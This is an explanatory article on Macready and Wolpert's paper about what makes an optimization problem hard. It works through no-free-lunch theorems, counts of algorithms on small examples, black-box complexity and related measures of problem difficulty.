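# Macready and Wolpert's "What Makes an Optimization Problem Hard?"

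## What did Macready and Wolpert ask, and in what setting?

An optimization problem consists of a set of possible solutions, a rule that gives each one a score, and the task of finding a solution with as low a score as possible. In the travelling salesman problem, for instance, the possible solutions are the orders in which a salesman could visit a list of cities, and the score is the length of the trip. Some optimization problems are reputed to be hard, usually because particular algorithms perform poorly on them, but a different algorithm might do better. In *What Makes an Optimization Problem Hard?*, Macready and Wolpert (1995) asked whether difficulty belongs to the problem itself or only to the combination of a problem and an algorithm.

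Macready and Wolpert started from a measure of how hard a problem is for a particular algorithm, then made it independent of the choice of algorithm in two ways. They found that all problems are equally hard when hardness is averaged over all possible algorithms, but that some classes of problems are harder than others when each class is judged by its best algorithm.

William Macready and David Wolpert, both trained in physics, were then at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. The paper first came out in May 1995 as the institute's working paper 95-05-046. Macready and Wolpert (1996) published the journal version in *Complexity*, volume 1, number 5, pages 40–46. (Some reference lists give the volume as 5, or the year as 1995.)

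"What Makes an Optimization Problem Hard?" is much less famous than *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997), which proved that all search algorithms perform equally when averaged over all problems and had more than 10,000 citations by the summer of 2020. In the 1997 article, Wolpert and Macready call the hardness paper the "companion paper" and refer readers to it for more results where, conversely, the problem stays fixed and the algorithm varies. They developed the two works at around the same time, and the hardness paper cites a first version of the no-free-lunch results from February 1995. The setting described below is the one in the no-free-lunch papers.

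### Problems, algorithms and evaluations

The search space X is the finite set of candidate solutions, and Y is the finite set of costs that a candidate can have. Requiring both sets to be finite excludes very little, because a digital computer stores a cost in 32 or 64 bits anyway. A cost function f assigns each candidate in X one cost from Y. Each cost function is one optimization problem, so "all problems" means all the ways of assigning costs to candidates. There are $|Y|^{|X|}$ of them, where the bars stand for the size of a set. Ten candidates and three possible costs already give $3^{10}$, or 59,049, problems.

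The person searching can learn about f only by picking an untried candidate and looking up its cost. A search algorithm a is a rule that chooses the next untried candidate based on the candidates and costs seen so far, and it also fixes where to start. One can picture a deterministic algorithm as a lookup table that lists the next candidate to try for every possible record of candidates and costs. Since X and Y are finite, the table is finite and so is the number of possible algorithms, which makes it meaningful to average over all of them.

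Some algorithms choose partly at random. Their rule returns probabilities over the untried candidates instead of a single candidate, and the theorem below still holds. The extreme case is random search, which ignores the costs seen so far and picks each untried candidate with equal probability. It is the natural baseline for comparing other algorithms.

After m evaluations the algorithm has produced a sample, a list of m different candidates and their costs in the order they were evaluated. The list includes every candidate evaluated, not only those the search moves to. Hill descending, for example, looks at all the neighbours of the current candidate and moves to the one with the lowest cost. If twenty of those neighbours are untried, that one move takes twenty evaluations.

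For many purposes the order of the costs does not matter, and it is enough to have a cost histogram, which counts how often each cost occurs. A run that found the costs 3, 1, 3 and 2 has a histogram with one 1, one 2 and two 3s. A performance measure is any number computed from the costs in the sample. The obvious choice is the lowest cost found, but the theory does not depend on that choice.

The setting also includes a prior over problems, P(f), the probability that each cost function f is the one to be solved. Wolpert and Macready defended using a prior even when someone has one definite problem to solve by pointing to what practitioners do. Someone with a particular travelling salesman problem will typically run the same algorithm they would run on any other travelling salesman problem of that sort. They therefore act as though they knew only the class their problem came from, and a prior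 that is zero outside that class describes this state of knowledge.

### What the setting leaves out

Computing time does not count, so an algorithm that calculates for an hour between evaluations scores the same as one that answers at once, provided they pick the same candidates. This large omission separates the work from computational complexity theory, which mostly studies the resources a machine needs, in the worst case, to find an optimal solution. Wolpert and Macready wanted to isolate the statistical side of search, meaning what the objective values seen so far reveal about those still unseen. They regarded the two approaches as complementary and left combining them to later work.

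Macready and Wolpert also ignored repeat evaluations, letting m be the number of distinct evaluations. Many real algorithms keep no record of the candidates they have visited, so they may evaluate the same one many times. How often this happens depends in a complicated way on both the algorithm and the problem, so there is no simple way to correct for it afterwards. In *The Mathematics of Search*, a longer working paper of July 1995, Wolpert and Macready explained that if repeats count, random guessing beats hill climbing on average over all cost functions, merely because it revisits candidates less often. They did not claim to be able to prove that theirs was the right basis for comparison, and they wrote "we wish them luck" of anybody who preferred another. The choice seems fairly harmless, since any program can avoid repeating an evaluation by storing the results.

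The last methods excluded are those that work on partial solutions, the best known of which is branch and bound. Suppose that the first five legs of a trip are already longer than the best complete trip found so far. Branch and bound can then discard every trip that begins with those five legs without evaluating any of them, because it knows that the length of a trip adds up leg by leg. An algorithm in the sense used here lacks that knowledge, since it receives only the total length of each complete trip. Hill climbing, simulated annealing (which sometimes accepts a worse candidate, but less often as the search goes on) and genetic algorithms (which recombine good candidates) all fit the definition in their usual forms. Wolpert and Macready left open how to express the knowledge behind branch and bound as a prior over problems.

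So "hard" here means hard for a searcher who learns about the problem only by trying complete solutions, and whose effort is measured by the number of different solutions tried.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Write $d^y_m$ for the list of costs, in order, that a run of m evaluations produces, and $P(d^y_m \mid f, m, a)$ for the probability that algorithm a produces that list on cost function f. The theorem is that for any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$, and any list of costs,

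$$\sum_f P(d^y_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d^y_m \mid f, m, a_2),$$

where the sum runs over all cost functions. Since every performance measure is computed from the list of costs, its average over all cost functions is the same for both algorithms too. Wolpert and Macready, in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, the working paper of February 1995, stated the result for histograms. The 1997 version covers the ordered list, so an algorithm cannot gain an advantage on average by reaching the low costs sooner.

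One strange-looking consequence is that, averaged over all problems, hill climbing does no better than hill descending at finding a maximum, and neither does better than random search.

The result holds because, in a uniform average over all cost functions, the costs already observed carry no information about the costs of untried candidates. After an algorithm has made some evaluations, the cost functions that agree with the results all assign the same costs to the candidates already tried. Because the average includes every cost function, every possible assignment of costs to the untried candidates occurs exactly once among these functions. Equal numbers of them therefore give any untried candidate each of the possible costs, so it makes no difference which candidate the algorithm picks next or how it uses the observed costs to choose.

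Counting also gives this result. For a deterministic algorithm a, a given list of m costs determines the cost function f at exactly m candidates. The other $|X| - m$ candidates can each have any of $|Y|$ costs, so the algorithm produces that list on $|Y|^{|X|-m}$ cost functions. This number depends on neither a nor the particular costs in the list. The formal proof reaches the same count by induction, establishing it for the first evaluation and then showing that each further evaluation divides it by $|Y|$.

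### Two candidates, two costs

The smallest interesting case has two candidates, A and B, and two possible costs, 0 and 1, where 0 is better. This gives $2^2 = 4$ cost functions. One algorithm starts at A and the other at B, and each then has only one candidate left to try.

| Cost function | Cost of A | Cost of B | Costs found, starting at A | Costs found, starting at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 |
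| $f_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0, then 1 | 1, then 0 |
| $f_3$ | 1 | 0 | 1, then 0 | 0, then 1 |
| $f_4$ | 1 | 1 | 1, then 1 | 1, then 1 |

After one evaluation, each algorithm has found a 0 on two of the four functions, so the average cost is ½ for both. Starting at A is better on $f_2$, starting at B is better on $f_3$, and the starting point makes no difference on the other two. After two evaluations, each algorithm has produced each of the four possible lists of costs exactly once, as the formula requires ($2^{2-2} = 1$).

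Adding a third candidate, C, gives eight cost functions and lets an algorithm choose its second candidate based on the cost of the first. Suppose it starts at A, then tries B if the cost of A was 0 and C if it was 1. Four of the functions give A a cost of 0, and two of those give B a cost of 0 while the other two give it a cost of 1. The remaining four functions give A a cost of 1 and split in the same way over C. Each list of two costs therefore comes up on two functions, again as the formula requires ($2^{3-2} = 2$). An algorithm that always tries A and then B gets the same totals, so adapting to the first cost gives no advantage when averaged over all eight functions.

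Under the theorem, any two algorithms have the same total performance across all problems, so each win and loss has to be weighted by its size, as Wolpert (2020) notes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*. One algorithm could beat another by a wide margin on a few cost functions and lose to it narrowly on many, and the theorem would still hold. The common summary that each algorithm wins on as many problems as it loses is therefore true in the table but imprecise in general.

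Algorithms can also tie when the average covers only some of the cost functions. Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, for a set of equally likely cost functions, all algorithms perform equally if and only if shuffling the costs among the candidates always gives a function in the set. The pair $f_2$ and $f_3$ meets this condition, since swapping the costs of A and B turns each into the other, and the two algorithms tie over that pair. If $f_3$ is removed from the full list of four, the remaining set doesn't meet the condition. Starting at A then finds a 0 immediately on two of the three functions, while starting at B does so on only one.

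Wolpert and Macready used the uniform average over all cost functions to work out what one can say about search before assuming anything about the world. They never claimed that real problems come uniformly from that set. But any conclusion drawn from the average about how an algorithm will do in practice depends on an assumption about P(f), the actual distribution of problems.

Reversing the roles of problem and algorithm avoids that difficulty. The no-free-lunch theorem fixes the algorithms and averages over problems, while "What Makes an Optimization Problem Hard?" fixes a problem and considers how different algorithms perform on it. Wolpert and Macready point out that results of this second kind hold whatever the real distribution of problems is. In the table, the theorem compares the last two columns, each taken over all four rows, while the hardness paper compares the algorithms within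 a single row. In the row for $f_2$, the algorithm that starts at A finds the 0 immediately, and the one that starts at B needs a second evaluation. In the row for $f_3$, these results are reversed.

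## Are some problems harder when all algorithms are counted?

A problem produces no results on its own, so any measure of hardness has to start with an algorithm working on it. *Hard Instances on Demand* (2026), a paper on generating difficult test problems, points out that a problem also has no running time until a solver is applied to it.

In their abstract, Macready and Wolpert (1995) give no formula for their measure or for the result that its average over all algorithms is the same for every problem. The account below is reconstructed from the companion papers, which work out how all algorithms together behave on one fixed problem. The measure in the hardness paper may differ in its details.

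### Counting the algorithms

Fix a cost function f, and let $N_i$ be the number of candidates with cost i. Now run every deterministic algorithm on f for m evaluations and note the cost histogram each one produces, with $c_i$ for the number of times cost i turned up. Wolpert and Macready proved in the 1997 article (as Theorem 4) that the fraction of algorithms producing a given histogram is

$$\frac{\prod_i \binom{N_i}{c_i}}{\binom{|X|}{m}},$$

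where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The denominator counts all sets of m candidates, and the numerator counts the sets with the right costs. The theorem therefore amounts to saying that equally many algorithms end up trying each set of m candidates.

The lookup table explains why. An algorithm tries the candidates $x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_m$ in that order exactly when its table's entry for the empty record is $x_1$, its entry for "$x_1$, with cost $f(x_1)$" is $x_2$, and so on for m entries. The other entries can be anything. The first of the m entries has $|X|$ possible values, the second $|X|-1$, and the last $|X|-m+1$, so one table in $|X|(|X|-1)\cdots(|X|-m+1)$ follows this sequence. That number is the same for every sequence and every f. The same m candidates can be tried in $m!$ orders, and a deterministic algorithm follows at most one of them on a given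 function. The fraction of algorithms that try any given set of m candidates is therefore $m!$ times the fraction for one sequence, which is $1/\binom{|X|}{m}$.

The formula doesn't depend on which candidate has which cost. Shuffling the costs among the candidates can turn a smooth landscape into a jagged one, but the fractions stay the same. Wolpert and Macready help explain this in *The Mathematics of Search*, where they note that changing how the candidates are encoded changes the algorithm and not the cost function. Every algorithm on the original problem has a relabelled version that samples exactly the same costs on the shuffled problem, and a count of all algorithms includes both.

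The formula for the fraction of algorithms that produce a given histogram also gives the probability that random search produces it, because random search is equally likely to try any set of m candidates. Picking an algorithm at random from the full list and running it once is equivalent to random search.

### Eight candidates, three evaluations

Suppose that eight candidates are arranged in a row, seven with cost 1 and one, the optimum, with cost 0, and that an algorithm may evaluate three of them. Of the $\binom{8}{3} = 56$ possible sets of three candidates, 21 contain the optimum, so 3/8 of all algorithms find it.

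This case is small enough to count the algorithms themselves. An algorithm has 8 choices for its first candidate, 7 for its second after each of the two possible costs, and 6 for its third after each of the four possible pairs of costs. That makes $8 \times 7^2 \times 6^4 = 508{,}032$ algorithms, if we ignore table entries that are never used. Of these, 190,512 find the hole.

If the costs instead run from 0 to 7 along the row, the plain becomes a steady slope, and the problem looks much easier. An algorithm can try the fourth and fifth candidates, draw a line through their costs, and go to the place where the line reaches zero. It finds the optimum on its third evaluation, whichever end is low. On the plain, the first two costs will usually both be 1, so the algorithm has no hint of where to look next.

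The fraction of algorithms that find the optimum on the slope is still 3/8, because 21 of the 56 sets contain the optimum. The algorithm that follows the line down is matched by another that makes the same calculation and then goes to the top. The slope's regularity helps some algorithms and hinders others, and the two effects cancel over the full list.

The count does change if the plain has a second hole, so that two candidates have cost 0 and six have cost 1. Only $\binom{6}{3} = 20$ of the 56 sets miss both holes, so 9/14 of all algorithms (326,592 of them) now find an optimum.

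If hardness meant failing to find an optimum, the plain with one hole would be harder on average than the plain with two, which would contradict the abstract. The no-free-lunch theorem avoids this complication because every algorithm has the same average performance over all problems. An average over all algorithms still depends on the problem's cost histogram, and some problems have more good candidates than others.

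### The average and the number of winners

Comparing each algorithm with random search removes the difference. Let the hardness of a problem for an algorithm be the average performance of random search on that problem minus the algorithm's performance, where higher performance is better. The average performance of all algorithms on a problem equals that of random search, so the average hardness is zero for every problem. The result in the abstract presumably relies on a comparison of this kind, though not necessarily this one. Ranking the algorithms on each problem and using their percentiles would also give the same average for every problem.

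The 1997 article is also imprecise on this point. Wolpert and Macready state, as a corollary of a theorem about choosing between algorithms, that if one problem gives better average results than another with some set of algorithms, the second must give better average results with all the remaining algorithms. This is wrong for raw results. If one splits the 508,032 algorithms randomly in half, the plain with two holes will almost certainly give better average results in both halves. The statement does hold for two problems with the same cost histogram, or for results measured against random search. Their further conclusion, that no problem guarantees better-than-random results regardless of the algorithm, also holds.

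Looking back in 2020, Wolpert described the hardness paper as a way to compare how intrinsically hard two problems are by counting the algorithms that beat random search on each. This seems to contradict the abstract, which reports no distinction between problems under the average, but the two plains show how both can be right. A deterministic algorithm scores 1 if it finds an optimum and 0 if it doesn't, while random search scores its probability of success.

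| | One hole | Two holes |
|---|---|---|
| Score of random search | 3/8 | 9/14 |
| Share of algorithms that beat it | 37.5% | 64.3% |
| Margin by which they beat it | 5/8 | 5/14 |
| Margin by which the others lose | 3/8 | 9/14 |
| Average advantage over random search | 0 | 0 |

Fewer algorithms win with one hole, but they win by more, and the average is zero in both columns. The plain with one hole is the harder problem if we count the winners.

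The number of winners depends on how one scores performance, however. If the score is the lowest cost found, random search averages 1.25 on the slope after three evaluations, so every algorithm that has found the 0 or the 1 beats it. Those algorithms account for 36 of the 56 sets, or 64.3%. On the plain with one hole, the share stays at 37.5%. The slope is therefore easier than this plain when near misses count, although the two tie when only the optimum does.

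This difference arises because the slope has a second-best candidate worth finding and the plain doesn't. The slope's smoothness is irrelevant, since the same eight costs in a jumbled order would also give 64.3%. Neither the average nor the count of winners depends on local optima or ruggedness, which are often what people mean when they call a landscape hard to search.

Wolpert thought there should be a similar way to measure how hard a function is to learn from examples, but said nobody had yet worked it out.

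### How unusual is a good result?

Theorem 4 also shows how rare it is for an algorithm to do much better than random search on a large problem. Write $\alpha_i = c_i/m$ for the share of the sample that has cost i, and $\beta_i = N_i/|X|$ for the share of the whole search space that has it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(\alpha \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_i \alpha_i \ln \frac{\alpha_i}{\beta_i},$$

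measures how far the first set of shares is from the second. It is zero if they agree and positive otherwise. For a large sample that still covers only a small part of the search space, the fraction of algorithms producing the histogram is approximately

$$C\,\frac{e^{-m D(\alpha \| \beta)}}{\prod_i \sqrt{\alpha_i}},$$

where C does not depend on the sample's shares. The exponential matters most. Any fixed departure from the problem's own mix of costs becomes exponentially rarer as the number of evaluations grows.

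For example, suppose that half the candidates in a huge search space are good and half bad. A sample of 100 with exactly 70 good ones has a divergence of about 0.082, and roughly one algorithm in 43,000 produces it. A sample of 200 with exactly 140 good ones has the same proportions, but only about one algorithm in 230 million produces it.

Most people care more about the best candidate found than about the whole sample. Let K be the number of candidates whose cost is above some threshold. An algorithm is still above the threshold after m evaluations only if all m of its candidates come from those K, so the fraction of algorithms in this position is

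$$\frac{\binom{K}{m}}{\binom{|X|}{m}} = \prod_{i=0}^{m-1} \frac{K-i}{|X|-i} \approx \left(\frac{K}{|X|}\right)^m,$$

where the approximation holds when the search space is very large compared with the sample. This is Theorem 7 of the 1997 article. On the plain with one hole it gives $\frac{7}{8} \times \frac{6}{7} \times \frac{5}{6} = \frac{5}{8}$ for the algorithms that miss the optimum, as it should.

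Wolpert and Macready proposed using the theorem as a benchmark. They set the threshold at the lowest cost that an algorithm found in a run, then calculate the fraction of all possible algorithms that would have done worse on that problem with the same number of evaluations. They called a result below one half "hardly a stirring endorsement".

Suppose an optimizer's best solution only just makes the top 1% of a very large search space. After 69 evaluations, about half of all algorithms have done that well ($0.99^{69} \approx 0.50$), and after 300 evaluations about 95% have. A published result like this can look impressive but be no better than random guessing.

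The benchmark requires knowing what share of candidates would have been better, which can rarely be calculated exactly. Wolpert and Macready suggest that the costs in many problems roughly follow a normal distribution, in which case their mean and variance are enough to estimate it. I would trust this approximation least in the far tail, where the best solutions are.

 Those solutions are few, and a small error in the assumed shape of the distribution can change their estimated number many times over.

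One can make the same comparison during a run by counting the evaluations the algorithm takes to find each improvement and comparing that count with what random search would need. If one untried candidate in fifty is better than the current best, random search needs about fifty evaluations to find one. An algorithm that takes ten is exploiting something about the problem, while one that takes eighty is doing worse than random search. Wolpert and Macready suggested plotting these differences to see when the search becomes harder or easier for the algorithm.

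### Who would use these algorithms?

The average over algorithms gives every lookup table equal weight, but nobody chooses algorithms that way. With a thousand candidates, two possible costs and 20 evaluations, an algorithm must choose its next candidate for each of $2^{20}-1$ possible cost histories, with nearly a thousand options each time. In a typical algorithm these choices follow no pattern, so writing them all down takes about 1.3 megabytes, while hill descending takes a few lines of code. The algorithms anyone would think of programming are such a tiny part of the total that they hardly affect the average.

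The theorem is compatible with everyday experience. If every method in common use does worse on one problem than on another, the first is harder for the people who use those methods, even though the averages over all algorithms are equal. But the theorem does imply that smoothness alone doesn't make a landscape easy for every algorithm. Once the cost histogram is fixed, any advantage over random search has to come from a fit between the algorithm and the problem.

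An average taken over a single problem also counts success by luck and success by method equally. The 190,512 algorithms that succeed on the plain with one hole happen to look in the right place. If the hole moves, some of them fail and other algorithms succeed. But the algorithm that follows the line on the slope still succeeds when the slope runs the other way. Only this second kind of success is useful to someone who doesn't know in advance which problem they face.

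One practical alternative is to leave out the useless algorithms. *Hard Instances on Demand* measures a problem's difficulty by the running time of the fastest solver in a chosen portfolio, so a problem counts as hard only if every solver is slow on it. An optimizer then searches for problems that score high on this measure. The measure can separate problems that are equally hard on average over all algorithms, but adding one good solver to the portfolio may make a hard problem count as easy.

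## Are some problems harder even for the best algorithm?

Macready and Wolpert's other way of removing the algorithm from the measure was to judge each problem, or class of problems, by its best algorithm. By this standard, some classes are harder than others.

The result has to be about classes, because a single problem is always easy for its best algorithm. For a travelling salesman problem with a thousand cities, one possible algorithm is a lookup table whose first entry is the shortest trip, so it finds the optimum in one evaluation. We may not know which table that is, but the measure only requires that it exist. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018), a survey of later work, states this one-evaluation result as a lemma and extends it to any class whose members all have an optimum in the same place.

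For a class of functions, one algorithm has to handle every member without knowing which it faces. The best algorithm still never needs more than $(k+1)/2$ evaluations on average for a class of $k$ functions, because it can list one optimum for each function and try them in random order. A class can be hard only if no short list of candidates includes an optimum for every member.

### Two classes of eight problems

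The following example illustrates the idea but does not come from Macready and Wolpert's paper. Eight candidates are again arranged in a row. Class A contains eight cost functions, each giving a different candidate a cost of 0 and the other seven a cost of 1. Class B also contains eight, but a candidate's cost is its distance from the hidden optimum. If the third candidate is the optimum, the costs along the row are 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. An algorithm's score on a class is the average number of evaluations it takes to find the optimum, including the one that finds it, across the eight functions.

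Averaged over all algorithms, the classes are equally hard. Each function has one optimum, which is equally likely to be evaluated anywhere from first to eighth, so finding it takes 4.5 evaluations on average.

The best algorithm for class A also takes 4.5 evaluations, as does every other algorithm. A cost of 1 rules out only the candidate just evaluated, and the rest stay equally likely to be the optimum. Shuffling the costs of any member of the class gives another member, which is Igel and Toussaint's condition for all algorithms to perform equally.

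A good algorithm for class B starts at an end of the row. If the first candidate has a cost of 5, the optimum must be the sixth. The end is the optimum for one of the eight functions, and the second evaluation finds the optimum for the other seven, so the average is $\frac18 \times 1 + \frac78 \times 2 = 1.875$ evaluations. No algorithm can do better, because a first guess is right for only one of the eight functions. Starting at the fourth candidate raises the average to 2.25, because a cost of 2 there, for example, could mean that the optimum is either the second candidate or the sixth.

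If some algorithms beat 4.5 on class B, others must do worse. The worst one also starts at the end and works out where the optimum is, but checks it last.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all algorithms | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Best algorithm | 4.5 | 1.875 |
| Worst algorithm | 4.5 | 7.125 |
| Information from the best first look | 0.54 bits | 3 bits |

The last row explains the difference. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so locating one optimum among eight candidates takes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. In class A, the first look returns a 0 with probability 1/8 and a 1 with probability 7/8, and yields on average

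$$\tfrac18 \log_2 8 + \tfrac78 \log_2 \tfrac87 \approx 0.54 \text{ bits}.$$

Most of this information comes from the rare hit, and a miss yields only 0.19 bits. In class B, a look at the end returns one of eight equally likely distances, which supplies all 3 bits.

Subtracting the performance of random search first, as in the reconstruction of the average measure, does not change the comparison, because random search takes 4.5 evaluations on both classes. But the subtraction can mislead when random search performs differently on the two problems. On the plains with one and two holes, the best algorithm for each always succeeds. Its chance of success exceeds that of random search by 5/8 with one hole and by only 5/14 with two, so the plain with one hole would count as the easier problem. The raw number of evaluations seems the safer measure when judging problems by the best algorithm.

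### Black-box complexity

Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2003), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Randomized Search Heuristics in Black-Box Optimization*, developed a theory around a measure of this kind. They imagine a black box that holds one cost function from a known class and returns the cost of any candidate the searcher submits. The black-box complexity of a class F is the number of evaluations the best algorithm needs on the worst member,

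$$\min_a \max_{f \in F} E[T(a, f)],$$

where $T(a,f)$ is the number of evaluations up to and including the first optimum, and E is the average over any random choices the algorithm makes.

Random choices help here. A searcher who always tries the candidates of class A from left to right needs eight evaluations when the optimum is last, while one who tries them in random order needs 4.5 on average, wherever the optimum is.

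To prove that no algorithm can do better, Droste and colleagues use a principle that Andrew Yao published in 1977. Under any prior over the class, the best deterministic algorithm needs a certain number of evaluations on average. Every randomized algorithm needs at least that many, on average, on the function in the class it handles worst. For class A, a uniform prior gives a bound of 4.5, which random search achieves. For class B, it gives 1.875, and a searcher who starts at an end never needs more than two evaluations, so the black-box complexity of B is between 1.875 and 2.

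Class A is a small version of the "needle in a haystack" problem, whose black-box complexity is $(|X|+1)/2$ for a search space $X$ of any size. This is the highest possible value, because random search needs no more than that many evaluations on average for any class.

The class BinaryValue is at the other extreme. Each candidate is a string of n binary digits, and the optimum is a hidden target string. Higher scores are better in this class and in the others below, unless costs are mentioned. Matching the target in the first position adds 1 to the score, in the second 2, in the third 4, and so on. Suppose the target is 101 and the searcher tries 110. The score is 1, so the first digit must be right and the other two wrong, and the next try is 101. Droste and colleagues give the black-box complexity as $2 - 2^{-n}$, which is 1.875 for three digits, where there are eight candidates.

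The gap grows quickly with the size of the search space. Strings of 20 binary digits give 1,048,576 candidates. The needle class then needs about 524,000 evaluations, but BinaryValue still needs fewer than two.

Many classes lie in between. In OneMax, the score is the number of digits that match the target. The searcher has to learn n bits, and a score between 0 and n supplies at most $\log_2(n+1)$ of them, so with 1,000 digits any algorithm needs at least 100 evaluations. According to the 2018 survey, the true number for large n is between about $n/\log_2 n$ and twice that. The upper bound comes from evaluating about $2n/\log_2 n$ suitably chosen strings, then calculating the only target consistent with all the scores.

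Counting bits gives only a lower bound, which can be weak because the count assumes that all possible scores are about equally likely. That is far from true for a needle-in-a-haystack problem, where almost every evaluation returns the same score.

A class of functions without local optima can still be hard, even for the best algorithm. In a unimodal function on binary strings of length n, every string except the optimum has a better neighbour that differs in one digit, so a searcher who keeps moving to better neighbours can never get stuck. Droste and colleagues proved that the black-box complexity of the class of all such functions grows exponentially with n. Their proof uses functions with a long, narrow path that winds at random through the search space, with the score rising by one at each step. Following the path takes an enormous number of steps, and the scores elsewhere contain no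 information about where it ends.

### When computation is free

Black-box complexity, like Macready and Wolpert's setting, ignores the computing done between evaluations, which can greatly affect how hard a problem appears. In a network of people, a clique is a group who all know one another, and MaxClique is the problem of finding the largest one. Let the score of a group be its size if it is a clique and zero if it isn't. A searcher can submit every pair of people to learn the whole network, work out the largest clique without further evaluations, and then submit it. For n people this takes $\binom{n}{2}+1$ evaluations. With 100 people that is 4,951, although there are $2^{100}$ possible groups.

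But MaxClique is NP-hard, which means that an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check efficiently. "Efficient" means that the number of computing steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The step that black-box complexity does not count may take exponential time.

An easy computing problem can also have the highest possible black-box complexity. Textbook algorithms quickly find the shortest routes from one place to all others when they have a list of the distances. Droste and colleagues turned this into a black-box problem in which each candidate is a complete set of routes and the box reports only its total length. If the connections in one particular set have length 1 and all other connections are infinitely long, every other candidate has an infinite total length, and the searcher faces a needle in a haystack.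 They also considered a box that reports the length of the route to each place separately, and the complexity then grows only linearly. Black-box complexity therefore depends on what the box reports as well as on the task.

One response is to restrict the algorithms. Droste and colleagues suggested limiting the computing time between evaluations, or the number of past results an algorithm may store. In *Black-Box Search by Unbiased Variation*, Lehre and Witt (2010) objected that the original model gives some well-known test problems a complexity lower than popular search methods usually achieve. On OneMax, for instance, a simple evolutionary algorithm takes on the order of $n \log n$ evaluations.

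Researchers have therefore also studied models that restrict how an algorithm produces new candidates. In one model, an algorithm can make a new candidate only by altering a single earlier one, without favouring any position or digit. A single known function can then require on the order of $n \log n$ evaluations, because even an algorithm that knows the optimum has to reach it through such alterations. The lemma that every single problem is easy depends on the algorithm being free to try any candidate at any time.

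### Counting computing steps

Computational complexity theory also defines a problem's difficulty by the best algorithm for it. As Moore describes the theory in *Gardens of Forking Paths*, a problem is easy if some algorithm solves it efficiently and hard if none does. The algorithm receives a full description of the problem, such as the list of distances or the network, and its efficiency is measured in computing steps. Here too, a single problem is trivial, since some program prints the answer. A "problem" such as MaxClique is therefore an infinite class that includes networks of every size.

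A recent example is the Unique Games Conjecture, proposed by the computer scientist Subhash Khot in 2002. A unique game has many variables, each with a value from a fixed list, and many constraints on pairs of variables. In each constraint, the value of either variable determines the value of the other. If some assignment meets all the constraints, it is easy to find, because one can guess the value of one variable and use the constraints to work out the others. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes hard when the best assignment meets nearly all of the constraints. With a long enough list of values, he proposed, it is NP-hard to distinguish a game in which 99% of the constraints can be met at once from one in which no more than 1% can. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the problem in general terms as one that can be extremely hard even for someone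 willing to accept a poor approximation.

OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the conjecture on October 6, 2026, with a certificate from the proof checker Lean. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof implies many optimization problems are NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than semidefinite programming relaxation does. This standard method replaces the original problem with an easier one over continuous quantities.

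One such problem is Max-Cut, where the goal is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. An algorithm by Michel Goemans and David Williamson guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum on every network. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a separate, direct proof that guaranteeing any higher fixed percentage is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with efficiently checkable solutions have no efficient algorithm, then no efficient algorithm, known or not yet invented, can guarantee even 88%. This limit applies to guarantees across all networks, so an algorithm may still do much better than 88% on most networks that people encounter.

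Results like this depend on an unproved assumption, and such assumptions sometimes turn out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) held that deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true takes exponential time in the number of variables. Many researchers used it to prove that other problems are hard. In late October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both posted proofs that the hypothesis is false, and a month later Cook (2026) reported a simpler proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

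Szeider points out in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the lower bounds that rested on the hypothesis have lost their basis. He also calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, so it makes no difference to any problem that fits in a computer. The refutation does not affect P ≠ NP, which is a weaker assumption. The lower bounds of Droste and colleagues need no such assumption, because they count only evaluations.

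### Can one measure the difficulty of a single problem?

Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter, in *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?*, proposed a measure for single problems whose formula is known. A program receives the formula, the constraints and the required precision, and has to find the optimum. The difficulty of the problem is

$$\min_p \left\{ \ell(p) + \log_2 t(p) \right\},$$

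where $\ell(p)$ is the length of program p in bits, $t(p)$ is its running time in steps, and the minimum is over all programs that solve the problem.

A program that prints a memorized answer would make every problem with a short answer look easy. To prevent this, Alpcan and colleagues require a certificate, a proof that the answer is right. For example, they maximize $3x^2 + x$ for x between −1 and 1. The maximum is at $x = 1$, but a program that prints only "1" doesn't count. The certificate can use calculus. The slope is zero only at $x = -1/6$, so the maximum must be there or at one of the ends, and comparing the values at these three points shows that it is at $x = 1$. The problem is easy because this proof is short.

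Taking the logarithm of the running time lets us compare knowledge stored in the program with knowledge gained by searching. Suppose the shortest answer with its certificate takes m bits to write down. A program that contains it is about m bits long and prints it quickly. A short general program can instead check every string of bits in order of length. It finds the answer after about $2^m$ attempts, so the logarithm of its running time is about m, plus a smaller term for the time each check takes.

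This is a reasonable way to avoid the lookup table that happens to start at the optimum. However, program length depends on the programming language. Changing the language shifts the measure by at most a constant, which hardly matters for large problems but could exceed the difference between two small ones. The measure also applies to a different situation from Macready and Wolpert's, since their searcher has no formula to analyse.

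Researchers in evolutionary computation have proposed many statistics for predicting how hard a problem is before anyone spends a long time on it, such as the correlation between a candidate's score and its distance from the optimum. Jun He, Colin Reeves, Carsten Witt and Xin Yao proved in 2007 that, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, no general predictor of difficulty can run in polynomial time.

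A simple case suggests why it can be hard to predict how difficult a problem is. Take a logical formula, and give each assignment of true and false to its variables a cost of 0 if it makes the formula true and 1 if it doesn't. If no assignment makes the formula true, every assignment has a cost of 1, so the first one evaluated is optimal. If exactly one does, an algorithm that uses only the costs has to try assignments until it happens to find that one. Predicting the difficulty would require telling these two cases apart, which is believed to be intractable.

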